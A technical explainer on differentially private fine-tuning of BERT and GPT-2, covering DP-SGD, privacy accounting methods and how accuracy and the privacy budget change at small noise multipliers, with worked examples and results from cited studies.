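# Differentially private fine-tuning of BERT and GPT-2: accuracy and privacy at small noise multipliers

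## What is differentially private fine-tuning?

Differentially private fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a private dataset while putting a mathematical limit on what the finished model can reveal about any one training example. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general language from public text and trains it further on a smaller dataset for one task, such as a hospital's notes or a company's customer messages. At every update, the private version shortens any example's contribution that exceeds a fixed length, the clipping norm C, and then adds random noise to the total.

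The noise multiplier, written σ, is the standard deviation of that noise divided by C. A large σ hides individual examples well but lowers the model's accuracy. A small σ, here below about 1, lowers accuracy less, but the formal privacy guarantee weakens quickly as σ falls. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from the BERT and GPT-2 model families and from tasks that involve classifying sentences into a few categories.

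### BERT and GPT-2 as sentence classifiers

Google released BERT in October 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), blanked most of them out, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and the large version has 24 layers and 340 million. RoBERTa, used in many of the private experiments, is a 2019 retraining of the same design.

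BERT needs only a small addition to become a classifier. Every input begins with a special classification token that stands for no word. Each layer mixes information between tokens, so by the last layer the vector at that position (768 numbers in the base version) can summarise the whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues multiply this vector by a new matrix with one row per category, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For a two-way task on the base model, the matrix adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million. Training then adjusts all the weights, old and new, which is called full fine-tuning. Without privacy, three passes over the data in batches of 32 were enough.

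One weakness of this design is that the classification vector loses useful information held in other tokens and the middle layers, according to work by Behrendt and colleagues cited in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Another is that the new matrix starts from random values, so the model has to learn it through the noise of private training. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) avoided this second problem by rewording the task as filling in a blank, which BERT was already trained to do. For sentiment, they added "It is" and a blank to the end of each film-review sentence, then compared the model's probabilities for "awesome" and "terrible" in the blank. This raised private accuracy by about 3 to 5 points.

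OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a simpler task, predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The largest version has 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI at first withheld it for fear of misuse and released the family in stages, starting with a model it said had 117 million weights (Li and colleagues give 125 million for the smallest GPT-2). It later published the largest model's weights too.

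In GPT-2, each token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation explains. The first token's vector therefore contains no information about the rest of the text, so a classifier has to use the last token's vector, which can reflect all of it. The software library vLLM, for example, passes that vector through one added linear layer to get a score for each category.

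### Datasets and scores

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathers nine existing English tasks into one benchmark, and five of them recur in the private-training literature. SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. CoLA consists of sentences from books and articles on linguistic theory, labelled by whether they are grammatical. In MNLI, the model must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. In QQP, it must decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

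IMDb, which is not part of GLUE, contains 50,000 labelled film reviews, half for training and half for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The task is the same as in SST-2, but an IMDb review is typically a couple of hundred words long.

The class shares behind the constant guesses below come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), and the BERT scores from Devlin and colleagues.

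| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Accuracy of the best constant guess (development set) | BERT-base test score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | 50.9% | 93.5 (accuracy) |
| IMDb | sentiment of a full review | 25,000 | 50% (test set) | – |
| CoLA | grammatical or not | 8,551 | 69.1% | 52.1 (MCC × 100) |
| MNLI | implies, contradicts, neither | 392,702 | 35.5% | 84.6 (accuracy) |
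| QNLI | sentence answers question or not | 104,743 | 50.5% | 90.5 (accuracy) |
| QQP | same meaning or not | 363,846 | 63.2% | 71.2 (F1 × 100) |

Accuracy is the share of examples that the model labels correctly. It is misleading when one category is much larger than the other. In the CoLA row, for example, a classifier that labels every sentence grammatical still scores 69%. This matters for private training because too much noise can make a model give every example the same label.

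Two other scores guard against this. Call one category positive, and let TP and TN be the numbers of correct positive and negative labels, FP the number of wrong positive labels and FN the number of wrong negative ones. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It ignores correct negatives, so a model that never finds a matching pair of questions scores 0 on QQP. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four counts:

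MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and by convention a constant guess gets 0. Suppose a classifier labels 100 sentences, 70 of them grammatical, and gets 60 of the grammatical and 15 of the ungrammatical ones right. Its accuracy is 75%, five points above always guessing "grammatical", and its MCC is 750/1,984, or 0.38.

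The caption in Devlin and colleagues' BERT paper calls the CoLA score of 52.1 an accuracy, but it must be an MCC, since always guessing the most common label would get well above 52% accuracy. The paper reports F1 on QQP, whereas most private-training papers report accuracy, so a score in the 70s and one in the 90s can describe equally good models.

### What a fine-tuned model can leak

Fine-tuning usually lowers a model's error more on its training examples than on similar text from elsewhere. An attacker can exploit this difference, because a sentence the model is unusually confident about was probably in the training data. For a dataset of psychiatric notes, for example, membership alone is sensitive. Models that generate text can also reveal what the examples contain, and Li and colleagues point to earlier work showing that large language models can memorise and reconstruct sensitive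 training examples. Copying text out of a classifier is harder because it outputs only labels and probabilities, but anyone who has its weights can inspect far more than those outputs.

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits all such attacks at once by limiting how much any one record can change the result. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the version that model training uses. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

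Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the whole training run and the output is the trained model. The inequality has to hold in both directions, since D and D′ can swap places. If ε = 0 and δ = 0, the probability of getting any given model is the same with or without the record, so the model cannot depend on the data at all. At ε = 3 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 20, and at ε = 8 by a factor of almost 3,000. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain sentence was in the data can become at most 73% sure after seeing a model trained with ε = 1, 95% sure with ε = 3, and 99.97% sure with ε = 8.

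The δ term allows for rare outcomes in which the factor e^ε fails. The larger the dataset, the smaller δ has to be. A procedure that published one record at random would meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ of roughly 1/N, where N is the number of records, yet it would not be private. Abadi and colleagues therefore want δ below 1/N, and Li and colleagues set it to 1/(2N), which is about 0.000007 for SST-2.

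In both of these papers, two datasets are neighbours if one is the other plus a single record. Some other papers instead define neighbours as datasets of the same size that differ in one record. Adding or removing a record changes a sum of clipped contributions by at most C, but replacing one can change it by 2C, so the same σ gives a weaker guarantee under replacement.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. In sentence classification, a record is one sentence or sentence pair with its label. Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020), in *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*, divide ε by the number of sentences a person contributed to get that person's guarantee. This is backwards, because under the standard group privacy result, ε for a person with k sentences is up to k times larger, and δ grows too.

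The guarantee of Abadi and colleagues holds even against an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the model's weights and may control all the training data except the example being protected. Neither side information nor later processing of the output weakens the bound.

### From noisy sums to DP-SGD

The usual way to meet the definition is the Gaussian mechanism. It publishes a number f(D), computed from private data D, plus a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ times the sensitivity of f. The sensitivity is the most that f can change between neighbouring datasets. A count of positive reviews, for instance, has sensitivity 1, since one more review raises it by at most 1. For a single release, Abadi and colleagues quote a classical result that the mechanism meets the definition if δ ≥ (4/5)·exp(−(σε)²/2) and ε is below 1. With δ = 0.00001 and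 ε just under 1, this gives σ of about 4.75. Noise multipliers (σ) below 1 fall far outside the range of that formula, so private fine-tuning relies instead on a privacy accountant, a program that calculates ε from σ, the sampling rate, the number of updates and δ.

DP-SGD, a private form of stochastic gradient descent by Abadi and colleagues, adds noise to the gradient at each training step. The gradient is a vector that measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Abadi and colleagues explain that adding noise only to the final weights would fail, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the final weights of a neural network, and noise large enough for the worst case would make the model useless. With batch size B and clipping norm C, one update goes as follows.

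1. Draw a batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q = B/N. The number of examples drawn varies around B.
2. For each example in the batch, compute its own gradient g.
3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is its length. Gradients no longer than C stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
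5. Add to each coordinate of the sum an independent normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by B.
7. Subtract the result, times the learning rate, from the weights.

Clipping gives the sum a sensitivity of C, so step 5 is the Gaussian mechanism applied to that sum. Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but after averaging, so one extreme example can still dominate the average. Step 6 divides by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on whether a given example was present. The algorithm adds noise once per update. Adding it to every example's gradient before averaging, as in Kerrigan and colleagues' formula, would make the noise in the average √B times larger for the same σ.

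Suppose a model has only two weights, B = 2, C = 1 and σ = 0.5, and the two examples in the batch have gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The length of (3, 4) is 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, which is short enough to stay unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). The noise has standard deviation 0.5 in each coordinate, and if the draws are 0.35 and −0.60, the noisy sum is (1.25, 0.60). Dividing by the batch size gives (0.625, 0.30). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by −0.0625 and −0.03. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient would have been (1.65, 2.2), so the private update is shorter and points in a different direction.

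If the example with gradient (3, 4) is removed, the clipped sum falls to (0.3, 0.4), a shift of length 1, where the raw sum would have shifted by 5. The shift of 1 is two standard deviations of the noise. An observer who saw only this noisy sum, and knew everything except whether the example was in it, could guess correctly about 84% of the time. In a real run, the random draw in step 1 makes guessing harder because the observer cannot know which updates used the example, but repeating the process over hundreds or thousands of updates removes some of this protection.

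Abadi and colleagues note that the privacy analysis assumes the independent draws of step 1, but that people usually shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches for efficiency. Step 2 can also take a lot of memory. A gradient for BERT-base has 110 million entries, about 440 megabytes at four bytes each, and a naive program stores one for every example in the batch. Li and colleagues avoid this with ghost clipping. Clipping requires only the length of each gradient, and for a linear layer that length can be computed from the layer's inputs and the error signal at its outputs, without building the gradient. A second backward pass, with each example's error scaled by its clipping factor, then produces the clipped sum directly. In their tests, this used about a third of the memory that Opacus, a standard library for private training, needed.

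Most work on language models uses DP-Adam instead of DP-SGD. Adam, the optimiser normally used to fine-tune these models, keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size. DP-Adam keeps steps 1 to 6 and feeds the noisy average into Adam's formulas. The privacy guarantee is the same because Adam's calculations happen after the noise is added, but the updates differ. At the first step, Adam's ratio reduces to the sign of the noisy gradient, so in the example above DP-Adam with the same learning rate would move both weights by −0.1, whatever the size of each coordinate.

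Both optimisers are sensitive to how training is set up. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists the clipping norm, noise multiplier, learning rate, batch size and activation function among the choices that strongly affect results.

### Early history

Song and colleagues in 2013 and Bassily and colleagues in 2014 published private versions of gradient descent before Abadi and colleagues gave DP-SGD its standard form in 2016. The main advance in 2016 was a privacy accounting method showing that many noisy updates cause much less privacy loss than earlier theory implied. The experiments were on small image-recognition tasks, with single-digit ε. Private training proved harder for language. McMahan and colleagues trained a private next-word model in 2017, but it had only 1.35 million weights and used data from more than 700,000 users.

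In 2020, Kerrigan and colleagues pretrained language models on public text without privacy, then fine-tuned them privately on a small private collection. The public text was the Brown corpus, a collection of general English, and the private data was 10,000 Reddit comments. The privately trained models were feedforward networks with three hidden layers. Training privately on the Reddit comments alone produced useless models. With public pretraining, the smaller network had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better) of 1,585 before fine-tuning, about 1,473 after private fine-tuning at σ = 1.1, and 1,038 after fine-tuning without privacy. Private fine-tuning thus achieved about a fifth of the improvement possible without privacy. GPT-2 scored 45, but it was fine-tuned only without privacy. The experiment supports public pretraining but provides little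 evidence about how a transformer behaves under noise.

Early attempts to fine-tune BERT privately were discouraging. According to Li and colleagues, Dupuy and colleagues reported private BERT fine-tuning in 2021 with ε of at least about 100, which guarantees almost no privacy. Yu, Naik and colleagues note in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2022) that Basu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT privately in 2021 and saw significant drops in performance.

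Two groups improved private fine-tuning at the same time in 2021. Yu and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and trained a small set of new ones, under 1% of the total. Their RoBERTa-large reached 87.8% on MNLI at ε = 6.7, against 90.2% without privacy. They also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, the largest model trained privately at that point. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, using much larger batches and higher learning rates than people use without privacy. With the fill-in-the-blank wording, their RoBERTa-large reached 93.0% on SST-2 at ε = 3.

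In Yu and colleagues' own runs, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base reached only 53.1% accuracy on MNLI, while Li and colleagues got about 83% at similar ε. Yu and colleagues later attributed their low figure to poorly chosen settings and low-precision arithmetic, and accepted that full fine-tuning can match their method. A bad result for private training may therefore be due more to the set-up than to the noise.

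Both groups used BERT-type models for classification and GPT-2 for writing text, such as restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. Yu and colleagues used modest noise throughout their experiments. Their main classification runs, with batches of 2,000 and 20 epochs, used noise multipliers of 0.92 on SST-2, 0.83 on QNLI, 0.66 on QQP and 0.65 on MNLI, and their GPT-2 runs used 0.6.

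## How do noise, batch size and epochs set the privacy budget?

In Yu and colleagues' MNLI run, a noise multiplier of 0.65 gave ε = 6.7. The same multiplier would have given a different ε with another batch size, dataset size or number of epochs. The ε that the privacy accountant computes depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps T and δ. It doesn't depend on the number of weights, because clipping limits the norm of each example's whole gradient, however many entries it has.

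For example, Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) trained the top layers of BERT on 53,710 sentences from SST-2 for 4 epochs, with a batch size of 128, in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*. The sampling rate is 128/53,710, or about 0.0024. One epoch takes about 420 steps, so the total number of steps, T, is about 1,680.

### Composition over steps

Each step of DP-SGD releases a noisy sum of gradients, and an attacker could combine what all 1,680 sums reveal. The simplest rule for the total privacy loss is basic composition, under which k procedures that each satisfy differential privacy with the same ε and δ = 0 together satisfy it with kε. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that no better rule is possible for k counts published with random noise if δ stays at 0. The combined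 loss in this example reaches kε only if the noise is positive in every count, which happens with probability 2^−k. A small positive δ lets a privacy accountant ignore such unlikely outcomes.

Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, gives a tighter bound over many steps by allowing a small δ. In Steinke's version, the total for k steps of ε each is at most kε²/2 + ε√(2k·ln(1/δ)). For 1,680 steps with ε = 0.01 each, basic composition gives 16.8, while advanced composition with δ = 0.00001 gives 2.05.

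The saving depends on how the privacy loss behaves. This loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output with the example in the data and its probability without the example. A loss of 0 means the output gives no evidence about whether the example was in the data. Steinke shows that when an example is in the batch and its clipped gradient has the full length C, the loss from one noisy sum follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. After k such sums, the mean is k/(2σ²) and the standard deviation is √k/σ.

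At σ = 2, the total privacy loss over k = 16 noisy gradient sums has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Over fewer sums, the standard deviation exceeds the mean, so the total grows roughly as √k in this range. At σ = 0.1, the same 16 sums give a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 40. The random variation is small relative to the mean, so the total grows in proportion to k.

### Random batches

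The random draw of each batch improves the guarantee, an effect known as privacy amplification by subsampling. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gave a general method for calculating it under different ways of drawing the batch. For the independent draws that DP-SGD uses, known as Poisson sampling, a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ) on its batch satisfies (ε′, qδ) on the full dataset, where

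ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

The formula comes from averaging over two cases. With probability 1 − q the example is absent from the batch, and the output has the same distribution as if the example were not in the data. With probability q it is present, and the probability of an output can differ by a factor of up to e^ε. The average factor is 1 − q + q·e^ε, and its logarithm is ε′.

When ε is small, ε′ is close to qε. At q = 0.0024, sampling cuts ε = 1 to 0.004, a factor of about 240, but it cuts ε = 10 only to 4.0 and ε = 50 only to 44.0. Once e^ε is much larger than 1/q, ε′ is close to ε − ln(1/q), so sampling subtracts a fixed amount, about 6 here.

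Sampling hides only whether a step used the example, and when the noise is small an attacker can see that directly. At σ = 0.1, an example whose gradient has the full length C shifts the noisy sum by ten standard deviations. An attacker who knows everything else about the batch can check whether the sum has moved at least half that distance. Noise alone moves it that far about three times in ten million, so the chance of even one false alarm across all 1,680 steps is about 1 in 2,000. The attacker can therefore identify the steps that used the example, and sampling hides almost nothing. At σ = 2, the shift is half a standard deviation, and the attacker can't reliably tell from any single step whether it used the example.

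### Rényi accounting

Steinke explains that it wastes privacy budget to calculate (ε, δ) for a single step, apply the sampling formula and then use advanced composition. This allows for rare events twice, once in converting the noise of each step into an ε and again in adding up the steps. The resulting ε grows as (q/σ)·√T·ln(T/δ), although (q/σ)·√(T·ln(1/δ)) is achievable for large enough σ.

Rényi accounting keeps a fuller description of each step's privacy loss, adds up these descriptions, and converts to ε only once, at the end. The accounting method that Abadi and colleagues introduced with DP-SGD was an early form of it, and Mironov published the general definition in 2017. It rests on the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are:

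D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)], with x drawn from P

The order α is a number above 1. A larger α gives more weight to rare outputs that reveal a lot. In units where C = 1, the cost of one step of DP-SGD is

g_α(σ, q) = D_α((1 − q)·Normal(0, σ²) + q·Normal(1, σ²) ‖ Normal(0, σ²))

The distribution on the right is noise alone, which is what an attacker sees if the example is not in the dataset. The mixture on the left applies if it is: usually noise alone, but with probability q noise shifted by 1. When α is a whole number, the cost has an exact formula,

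g_α(σ, q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ (α choose k)·(1 − q)^(α−k)·q^k·e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), summed over k = 0, …, α

For α = 2 this simplifies to ln(1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Costs at the same order simply add, so T steps cost T·g_α(σ, q). The conversion to ε then picks whichever order gives the smallest result:

ε = min over α of [T·g_α(σ, q) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)]

A low order makes the first term small and the second large, and a high order does the opposite. For the BERT run at σ = 1 with δ = 0.00001, the two terms are 0.09 and 1.28 at order 10, 0.10 and 1.15 at order 11, and 0.36 and 1.05 at order 12. The best whole-number order is 11, which gives ε = 1.25. A tighter conversion from 2020, which Bok (2026) uses in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, replaces the second term with ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(αδ)/(α − 1) and lowers ε to 0.91.

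In practice, people usually choose the privacy budget first and then calculate how much noise it requires. Li and colleagues, for example, chose ε and δ, fixed the batch size and number of steps, and searched for the σ that met the budget.

### An approximation for large noise

For quick estimates, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2023), in *TAN Without a Burn*, reduce σ, q and T to a single number, the total signal-to-noise ratio η:

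η² = q²T/(2σ²)

Over T steps, an example with a gradient of length C contributes TC/N on average to the sum of the averaged gradients. The noise in that sum has variance TC²σ²/B². Dividing the square of the contribution by the variance gives q²T/σ², which is 2η². Since T = E/q, the definition can also be written

η² = BE/(2Nσ²)

At a fixed σ, doubling the batch size increases the privacy loss as much as doubling the number of epochs, and doubling the dataset size offsets either change.

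When σ is above about 2, Sander and colleagues found that the cost of one step is very close to αq²/(2σ²). The cost of the whole run is then αη², and the minimum over α has a simple form:

ε ≈ η² + 2η√ln(1/δ)

They tested this by plotting ε against σ for several values of T, adjusting q each time to keep η constant. One plot used η = 0.13, where the approximation gives ε = 1, and the other used η = 0.95, where it gives ε = 8. The curves were flat above σ = 2, but ε rose steeply below that, which they call the "privacy wall". They concluded that a meaningful budget needs σ of at least about 0.5. Both thresholds are rules of thumb that they read off the plots. Their experiments trained image classifiers, but the privacy accounting is the same for text.

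The approximation fails at small σ because it uses 1/σ² where the exact privacy loss contains e^(1/σ²) − 1. The two terms are nearly equal when σ is large, but the exact term is 1.14 times the approximate one at σ = 2, 1.7 times at σ = 1, 13 times at σ = 0.5 and about 555,000 times at σ = 0.25. For orders above 2, the approximation fails at larger σ, since the exponent in the exact formula is k(k − 1)/(2σ²) and k runs up to α. For the BERT run at σ = 1, the approximation is valid only if the accountant can use an order of about 50. The exact privacy loss more than triples between orders 11 and 12, so the accountant cannot use orders anywhere near 50.

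For Yu and colleagues' MNLI run, the approximation gives ε of about 2.5 at δ = 0.00001, while they reported 6.7. Above the threshold, the error is smaller and the approximation overestimates ε. When Faustini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on CoLA for 30 epochs at σ = 3.06, their accountant gave ε = 1, and the approximation gives 1.4.

Li and colleagues also found that η alone does not determine ε. If it did, the σ required for a fixed budget and number of epochs would be proportional to √q, as Tramèr and Boneh had reported for sampling rates of 1/128 and above. Li and colleagues checked this relationship for ε = 3, with 50,000 examples and 50 epochs, and found that it underestimates the noise needed at smaller sampling rates. A run that used it to set σ for a small batch would therefore exceed the intended budget.

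### The BERT run at seven noise levels

Faustini and colleagues chose seven values of ε in advance, from 1 to a million, and used a Rényi accountant to find the matching σ for each. They give no value for δ, so the last two columns of the table assume 0.00001.

| σ | ε from Faustini and colleagues' accountant | ε from the approximation | Upper limit on ε from counting uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.47 | 27 |
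| 0.478 | 10 | 1.0 | 73 |
| 0.254 | 100 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 0.137 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 540 |
| 0.101 | 10,000 | 5.1 | 920 |
| 0.078 | 100,000 | 6.8 | 1,500 |
| 0.042 | 1,000,000 | 13.9 | 4,700 |

Lowering σ from 1.00 to 0.478 multiplies the accountant's ε by ten, and lowering it again to 0.254 multiplies ε by another ten. The approximation's ε only about doubles at each step. At σ = 0.254 the approximation gives ε = 1.9, which would be a respectable budget, but the accountant gives ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy.

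The accountant's figures in the lower rows are far too high, though, as a separate argument shows. Suppose the attacker is told which batches contained the example, which can only make the attack easier. An example enters 4 batches on average, one per epoch, and the chance that it enters 16 or more is about 5 in a million. That uses up half of δ. For an example that enters at most 15 batches, the remaining half of δ gives

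ε ≤ 15/(2σ²) + 2√(15/(2σ²) · ln(1/0.000005))

This limit, shown in the last column of the table, is loose at large σ because it ignores the benefit of random batches. At σ = 0.137 and below, it is lower than the accountant's value, and at σ = 0.042 it is about 200 times lower. The reported million even exceeds the roughly 480,000 that the run would use if every step included the example.

A likely cause is the list of orders the accountant tries. As σ shrinks, the best order moves towards 1. At σ = 0.101 it is about 1.03, which gives ε of about 750, whereas an accountant whose lowest order is 1.1 would return about 4,300. Values of ε in the thousands or millions are therefore loose upper bounds, and the ratio between two of them does not measure a difference in privacy. The accountant's top three figures look much more reliable. At σ = 1.00, for instance, the 0.91 calculated above is close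 to the reported 1.

In this steep region, σ affects ε far more than batch size or epochs do. Faustini and colleagues' GPT-2 runs used the same batch size on both datasets, but CoLA had 5,056 examples and 30 epochs, while SST-2 had 53,710 examples and 3 epochs. BE/N was therefore 106 times larger on CoLA. By the approximation, CoLA should have needed 10 times as much noise for the same ε, but the accountant calculated 3.2 times as much at ε = 1 (σ of 3.06 against 0.957) and only 1.6 times as much at ε = 10 (0.747 against 0.458). Small increases in σ can therefore offset large increases in batch size or training time.

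### How ε grows with the number of epochs

With large noise, ε grows roughly as √T, so quadrupling the training time about doubles it. This is because η is proportional to √T in the approximation, and the term 2η√ln(1/δ) dominates when η is small. With σ = 2 and the same batch size, the BERT run would have ε of about 0.24 after 4 epochs, 0.47 after 16 and 0.96 after 64.

With small noise, ε becomes closer to proportional to T as training continues. At σ = 0.101, each batch that contains the example adds an average loss of about 1/(2σ²) − ln(1/q), which is 49 − 6 = 43. The example enters one batch per epoch on average, so the average loss rises by 43 per epoch. In a short run, much of ε covers the chance that an example enters far more batches than average, such as 15 when the average is 4. This part of ε grows more slowly than T. With the best order at each length, 4, 16 and 64 epochs give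 ε of about 750, 1,700 and 4,600. The first quadrupling of epochs multiplies ε by 2.2 and the second by 2.7, and the factor approaches 4 as training continues.

With an accountant whose lowest order is 1.1, ε would become almost exactly proportional to the number of epochs much sooner, because the total Rényi privacy loss at a fixed order is T·g_α by definition. At σ = 0.101, ε would rise from about 4,300 at 4 epochs to 16,900 at 16.

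### Tighter accountants

Rényi accounting gives a valid upper bound on ε, but the final conversion to (ε, δ) loses information. Newer accountants avoid this by tracking the entire distribution of the privacy loss. They round the possible losses of one step to a fine grid, use the fast Fourier transform to calculate the distribution of the sum over T steps, and then compute ε for the chosen δ. Steinke notes that such methods can come as close to the optimum as one likes, though this requires a finer grid and more computation. According to *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025), open-source software easily computes these distributions for DP-SGD. The libraries Opacus and JAX-Privacy include both kinds of accountant.

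Li and colleagues set σ by Rényi accounting for ε = 3 and ε = 8, then recalculated ε for the same runs with the numerical method and with a central-limit estimate. The central-limit estimate approximates the whole run as a single Gaussian release in which the example shifts the output by q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) standard deviations. The approximation becomes exact only as the number of steps goes to infinity.

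| Task | Numerical (ε = 3 by Rényi) | Central-limit (ε = 3 by Rényi) | Numerical (ε = 8 by Rényi) | Central-limit (ε = 8 by Rényi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.41 | 1.73 | 6.69 | 4.33 |
| QNLI | 2.57 | 2.00 | 6.87 | 4.75 |
| MNLI | 2.75 | 2.52 | 7.15 | 5.83 |
| QQP | 2.75 | 2.52 | 7.16 | 5.85 |
| Restaurant descriptions (GPT-2) | 2.75 | 2.68 | 7.27 | 6.77 |
| Dialogue (GPT-2) | 2.73 | 2.54 | 7.13 | 6.00 |

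The numerical method gives an ε 8 to 20% lower than the Rényi figure for the same trained model, or allows slightly less noise for the same ε. The central-limit estimates are lower still, but Li and colleagues cite work showing that they understate the true ε. On SST-2 the central-limit estimate is 4.33, about a third below the numerical figure, so it should not serve as a guarantee.

Better accounting cannot give a useful privacy guarantee to a run with very little noise. Most of the excess in Faustini and colleagues' ε of 10,000 for the BERT example comes from the accountant, but at σ = 0.101 even an exact accountant would give an ε above 500 for the worst-case example.

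The numerical methods are called "lossless" because they convert to (ε, δ) without loss. Bok found in October 2026 that a Rényi accountant can still give a smaller ε in one common setting, where every batch has the same size and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. An accountant models each training step with a worst-case pair of distributions, one for each dataset. A lossless accountant needs one pair that is worst for every ε. In this setting it has to combine two different pairs, and its bound becomes looser as steps accumulate. A Rényi accountant needs only the worst pair for a single order α, which Bok identified and used to calculate ε. In comparisons that included σ = 2 and σ = 6, the new Rényi ε was sometimes higher than the lossless one for short runs and lower for longer ones. For Poisson sampling with one record added or removed, as in the BERT example, both kinds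 of accountant can use the same worst-case pair, and the numerical method is still at least as good.

Bok's formulas also show that the privacy loss at small σ depends strongly on how neighbouring datasets are defined. When q is small, the loss per step is about αq²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2 if neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. If batches have a fixed size and neighbours differ by replacing a record, it is about αq²(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²)). This second loss is 4 times larger than the first when σ is large and about 55 times larger at σ = 1. Two papers with the same σ, q and T can therefore report very different values of ε, and at small σ these values are comparable only if both papers define neighbours in the same way.

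All of these accountants assume that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model sees only the final weights, which should reveal less. Bok cites several results from 2018 onwards that use this difference, and in some of them ε stops growing after enough steps. These results depend on restrictive assumptions, such as a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, and the loss of a transformer like BERT or GPT-2 is not convex. For these models, the standard accountants still add to ε with every step.

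## How much accuracy is lost as the noise multiplier rises?

A privacy accountant can calculate ε before training starts, but only experiments can show how much accuracy is lost at a given σ. Many papers report accuracy against ε alone. Two studies from Macquarie University cover a wide range of σ and list its value for every run. Both used small models fine-tuned to classify sentences, but their training methods were very different, and accuracy fell much faster in one study than in the other as σ rose.

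### BERT-base on SST-2, from σ = 0.01 to 0.5

Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, studied an attack that reconstructs training sentences from gradients. To test noise as a defence, they trained BERT-base on SST-2 with DP-SGD for 2 epochs at four noise multipliers, with C = 1 and δ = 0.00002. The first four columns of the table give their figures, and the last two are calculated from their F1 and MCC.

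| σ | ε | F1 | MCC | Accuracy | Share of sentences the model calls positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 million | 0.891 | 0.773 | 88.6% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 574.55 | 0.855 | 0.709 | 85.4% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 9.38 | 0.71 | 0.285 | about 60% | 75–92% |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.675 | 0 | 50.9% | 100% |

Estimating accuracy from F1 and MCC requires the numbers of positive and negative sentences in the evaluation set. Hugging Face's page on SST-2 lists 872 validation sentences, and a Stanford course handout counts 444 positive and 428 negative ones. With those totals, very few combinations of right and wrong answers produce a given pair of scores. At σ = 0.1, the reported F1 of 0.855 and MCC of 0.709 match a model that gets 374 positive and 371 negative sentences right, for an accuracy of 745/872, or 85.4%. At σ = 0.3, several combinations fit the rounded scores, with accuracies from about 59% to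 63%.

The row for σ = 0.5 describes a model that has stopped classifying. A model that answers "positive" every time gets all 444 positive sentences right, gets all 428 negative ones wrong and misses no positive sentence. Its F1 is

2 × 444 / (2 × 444 + 428 + 0) = 888/1316 = 0.675

and its MCC is 0. Both match the reported scores exactly, so the model almost certainly gave the same answer to every sentence. The match also supports the assumption that Li, Xu and Dras scored their models on these 872 sentences.

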